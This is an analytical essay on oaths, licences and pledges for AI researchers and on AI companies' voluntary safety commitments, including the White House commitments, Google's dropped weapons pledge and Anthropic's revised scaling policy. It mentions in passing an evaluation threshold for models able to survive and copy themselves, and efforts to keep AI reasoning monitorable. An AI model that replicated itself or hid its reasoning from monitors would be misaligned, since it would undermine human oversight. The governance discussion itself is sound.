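AI development differs from medicine in three ways. First, doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patients, and the people assessed by a system built for an insurer may want something quite different from what the insurer wants. Second, doctors have a long professional history in which scandals led to more specific rules, while software developers come from many fields and may never see the people their decisions affect. Third, hospitals have committees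 and procedures for turning principles into everyday practice. Developers have to work out for themselves what "fairness" or "dignity" requires, and can sincerely disagree. The Oxford Oath has this difficulty because those who swear it promise to honour human dignity.

The fourth gap is accountability. Mittelstadt cites research, including the ACM experiment, as evidence that a code needs enforcement. Signing a vague code requires nothing of developers but can improve their reputation. It may also give policymakers a reason to delay regulation, so an oath could harm the public even if it changed nobody's conduct.

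Medicine once lacked the professional institutions that Mittelstadt describes, so their absence from AI may be temporary. According to Sharma's history of medicine, in the mid-nineteenth century perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons wiped their noses and then probed wounds with bare hands. Faced with a wave of malpractice suits, American doctors campaigned for compulsory licences, and medical schools introduced harder entrance exams and longer courses. But doctors took decades to build these institutions, and AI is changing much faster than medicine was.

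AI researchers have no patient, which is a more lasting difference from doctors, but other professions don't have one either. A company pays its accountant, but investors rely on the accounts, and courts gradually allowed outsiders to sue accountants for careless work. Sharma wants AI engineers to owe a similar duty to the people their products affect. Accountants may therefore be a better model for AI than doctors, and the Dutch study of finance chiefs offers some hope that an oath can work in such a job. However, AI engineers have no agreed rules for deciding when a model is safe, as accountants do for reporting a profit.

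Mittelstadt and Sharma disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mittelstadt also proposed licences, starting with developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police, though he thought they were unlikely to be adopted soon. He was more worried about focusing on individuals, because employers limit what their developers can do. If the real problem is a company's business model, testing an engineer's skill would not reveal it, because the engineer may have built the product flawlessly.

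### If the most careful people refuse

An oath or pledge could also make AI more dangerous by driving away the people who take it most seriously. *Devil’s Advocate*, a post replying to an appeal to stop advancing AI, argues that the effect depends on how many skilled people the field has. If there are few, progress slows when the conscientious ones stay away, and if there are barely enough to make progress, it might stall. If there are already more than enough, the work continues with less thoughtful people. *Devil’s Advocate* maintains that AI has reached this last stage and that conscientious people should join the strongest teams.

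Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are conscientious, and an appeal persuades 200 of the conscientious ones to leave. The laboratory replaces all 200, but only 20 of the replacements are conscientious, because the appeal has also put off conscientious applicants. The conscientious share of researchers falls from 30% to 12%. George, the chemist whose replacement would have fewer scruples, faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

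One commenter replied that conscientious people are no better at making AI safe, because conscience affects only whether someone is willing to build AI, and people who work for AI companies have already agreed to build it. This seems too strong. Among employees who have agreed to build AI, conscientious ones are more likely to report a failed safety test or argue for delaying a release. But if managers ignore their warnings, these employees mainly help make the system more capable. Whether staying helps depends on how much influence conscientious employees have, which outsiders can seldom observe.

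The objection is strongest against a permanent promise not to work on AI. It is weaker against the conditional pledge, which is temporary and lets people stay in their jobs as safety researchers. It is also weaker against a compulsory licence, because any replacement would need the same licence and have to follow the same rules. An engineer who refused to release an untested model could expect a licensed replacement to have the same reason to refuse.

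A badly worded oath could have this effect even if nobody intended it to keep anyone out. A scrupulous engineer may decline to promise never to create anything irreversible because she does not know whether she can keep that promise. If a careless colleague signs without thinking, clients who prefer sworn engineers will choose the careless one. Narrow promises that a careful person can be sure of keeping, such as reporting every failed safety test to a named reviewer, would avoid this problem.

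### What an employer can do to a signer

AI researchers depend on their employers for pay and for access to the most advanced models. Many also have confidentiality duties, which can conflict with a promise to put the public first. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard such conflicts are to judge from outside, although it did not involve an oath or pledge.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

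OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

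The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They add that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

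Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, they did not leak information to the press about a new model, and former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

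Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. The same uncertainty would arise if an employer punished someone who had signed a pledge. The employer could be using some other breach of the rules as a pretext, or the signer could have really broken a rule and be blaming the pledge. Colleagues who could not tell which was true might decide that signing was too risky.

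Employees have more protection in large numbers. Mittelstadt took some hope from Google, which decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after staff protested against it in 2018. But he also cited organisers of a staff walkout who later complained of retaliation.

A licence could protect individuals too. Sharma argues that an engineer could refuse a dangerous instruction because following it would be malpractice, just as a doctor can refuse to see twice as many patients as is safe. Engineers could also cite professional rules that required them to share safety information outside the company. A tribunal could examine the evidence in a dispute like the one at OpenAI and decide whether a researcher had acted properly. It might side with the company, and even if it sided with the researcher, a licence would not restore their job, though it would help them find another.

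### Sorting by skill and commitment

As with healers, a pledge could sort AI researchers by competence only if they first had to pass a test that less able people usually fail. Leading laboratories already select for the ability to build powerful models, so a general programming exam would add little information about their staff. Researchers' safety skills are less certain. Sharma cites research suggesting that only a third of developers know how to test AI systems properly, and few AI degrees require a course on safety or ethics. Examiners could give candidates a model with a hidden fault and see whether they found it, or ask experienced evaluators to review the candidates' past work.

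Sorting researchers by commitment as well as skill would require demanding promises that somebody enforced. Suppose that 2,000 researchers include 500 who are both skilled and committed, 500 who are only skilled, 500 who are only committed and 500 who are neither. An examination passes 90% of skilled candidates and 20% of the others. Similarly, 90% of committed researchers and 20% of the others would accept the promises and their enforcement.

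| Requirement | Researchers who qualify | Both skilled and committed |
|---|---|---|
| An oath that anyone can swear and nobody checks | 2,000 | 500 (25%) |
| Examination only | 1,100 | 450 (41%) |
| Enforced promises only | 1,100 | 450 (41%) |
| Examination and enforced promises | 605 | 405 (67%) |

The examination and the oath work much better together than either does alone, though together they leave out 95 people who have both qualities. The result also depends on researchers being free to decline the oath. If an employer required everyone who passed the examination to swear it, all 1,100 would, and the share would fall back to 41%.

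A voluntary qualification would need a reward large enough to attract committed people. Governments and companies could provide one by giving qualified researchers the jobs where both qualities matter most, such as testing a model before release or investigating an accident. The qualification's examiners would have to be independent of the companies, or a company could fill those jobs with people who would approve whatever it wanted to release.

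## Public commitments by AI companies

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report their limitations. These pledges came from organisations, whereas the oaths proposed for AI researchers would bind individuals.

A company's directors, staff and owners change, and newcomers may feel little duty to keep a promise they never made. In laboratory experiments, many people under oath told the truth because they cared about their honour. But a company has no conscience, and each person involved in breaking its promise can think of the decision as someone else's.

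A company also tends to write its own promise and can change it later, unlike a Canadian engineer, who cannot change the words of the iron ring ceremony. Anthropic's board, for example, can amend the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies.

Competitors can make a promise harder to keep. Pausing work on a dangerous model might hurt a company much more if its rivals carried on than if they paused too, because it could lose customers and researchers to them. A company could therefore sincerely promise to pause, expecting its rivals to do the same, and then find that they carry on.

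### Scoring the White House commitments

Eight more companies made the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

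The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately judged whether each company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of the answers were debatable. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the one to "protect children".

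The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Study risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
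| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers | 35% |
| Work on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper reports two average scores for the commitment to secure them, because it gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Either average is lower than that of any other commitment. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

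### What the scores measure

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes the score for weight security, the lowest in the table, the hardest to interpret. By contrast, companies have good reason to publicise the rewards they offer for reporting flaws, so a low score there is better evidence that they did little.

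Scores can also be too high. The researchers used no leaks, news reports or outside analyses, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it did not follow consistently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Half the companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

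The commitments were also narrower than the scores suggest. Companies that signed in September 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than their best at the time. A company that released nothing stronger afterwards had arguably promised very little, but the researchers scored its leading model anyway.

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show that the promise caused it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

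Researchers could estimate the effect of signing by asking the same 30 questions about documents from before July 2023 and about companies that did not sign. Samsung and Naver, for instance, did not sign the White House commitments, though they joined similar ones in Seoul in May 2024. The estimate would be rough because there are so few companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example after six months, partly to show whether anything changed.

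### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's promise arose from its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a set of AI principles.

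Google's AI principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including "weapons or other technologies" whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards", but also mentioned "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not said how Google would be accountable for following them.

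In February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses from its *AI Principles*. It now promises to develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with "appropriate human oversight" and attention to international law and human rights. The 2018 principles also required weighing benefits against risks for some harmful technologies, but they excluded weapons whatever the benefits. A single weapon would have proved a breach of the old wording, whereas a critic would now have to show that Google had misjudged the benefits and risks, which is much harder.

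Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wanted democracies to lead, and companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the promise about weapons, and when a news agency asked about that promise, a spokesperson pointed to the post, according to Fortune (2025). The post explains why Google might want more defence work, but it doesn't explain why the company no longer needed a limit on that work.

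Amnesty International, in *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), called the reversal a "dangerous precedent". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), argued that Google had replaced a clear commitment with an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". Human Rights Watch, in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), argued that the episode showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. It conceded that outsiders did not know how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. Employees lost that argument when the principles changed in 2025, even if Google has not built a weapon since.

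### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the White House commitments. The policy set out safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to "pause the scaling" or delay a release if it could build a model before it had the matching safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

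The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little risk. It would have to admit the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

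Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a very powerful model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match that case. This resembles the conditional pledge proposed for AI researchers, except that Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions hold.

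Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

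In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quoted an employee who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quoted Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, who recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Mowshowitz still thought it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later.

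*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn more criticism than publishing a report that admits the danger. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about that. They also say the promise was always conditional, which is a fair description of the 2024 version but less so of the first, which had only the narrow emergency exception.

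Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, and it amended it before the policy ever required a pause. In that narrow sense, it kept its word. But if a company can withdraw a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, the promise is mainly a statement of what the company currently intends.

### What outsiders could infer

Suppose a promise to pause earns a company goodwill worth 20, for example from recruits and regulators. A company that keeps the promise loses 100 if it ever has to pause alone. One that rewrites the promise at that point loses only 30, through damage to its reputation.

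| Chance of having to pause | Company that would keep the promise | Company that would rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| 30% | 20 − 30 = −10 | 20 − 9 = 11 |

If a pause seems unlikely, a company that intends to keep a promise to pause and one that doesn't both gain by making it, so the promise doesn't distinguish them. If the chance of a pause is 30%, only the company that doesn't intend to keep the promise makes it. A promise to make a large sacrifice in the distant future can therefore attract companies that don't intend to keep it.

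If rivals would pause too, a company would lose only 20 by keeping the promise but 30 by rewriting it, so both companies would keep their word. This is the best argument for Anthropic's conditional commitments, but they have no effect if rivals carry on, which is the case that worries the critics most.

The actual promises involved some sacrifice. Google gave up renewing a Pentagon contract when it made its promise in 2018, so outsiders could infer that it cared more about its employees' objections than about that contract at the time. They could infer much less about what it would do seven years later. Anthropic introduced the next level of safeguards in May 2025. It credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with biological weapons, and describes the cost as reasonable. Its conduct therefore showed that it would accept a moderate expense, but not that it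 would stop development while other companies continued.

### Access, tests and law

Outsiders could learn more from such promises if someone independent could check them. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must have an outside reviewer examine the report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. If both hold, the reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, sees a nearly complete version, and can publish criticism.

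According to Anthropic's version history, in April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews of a report that Anthropic writes, and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to avoid scrutiny, although the trust is still part of the company's own governance. The reviewers would learn more if they could test the models and interview staff themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's report.

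A test fixed in advance would make it harder for a company to deny that it must act. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one, requiring stricter safeguards if a model succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher, but admitted that such judgments were "more subjective than we would like". A new policy that month set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Within weeks, Anthropic had to explain whether this meant progress in AI or the productivity of researchers.

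Vague thresholds matter because the company that declares one crossed also bears the burden of crossing it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level that would burden the company. An outside body could set the tests and replace them as they became outdated. This would answer Anthropic's objection to fixed lists without letting the company choose when the tests change.

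If the promise in the example were legally binding and breaking it carried a fine of 150, pausing would be cheaper than breaking it, even for a company that paused alone. At a 10% chance of a pause, both companies would still promise, and both would keep their promises. The promise would not reveal which company was more committed, but it would change the less committed company's conduct.

As Anthropic describes them, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most advanced AI to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic now has a separate document to comply with them. Such rules make it harder for a company to have no policy, but unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, a company can still comply by publishing a weaker framework.
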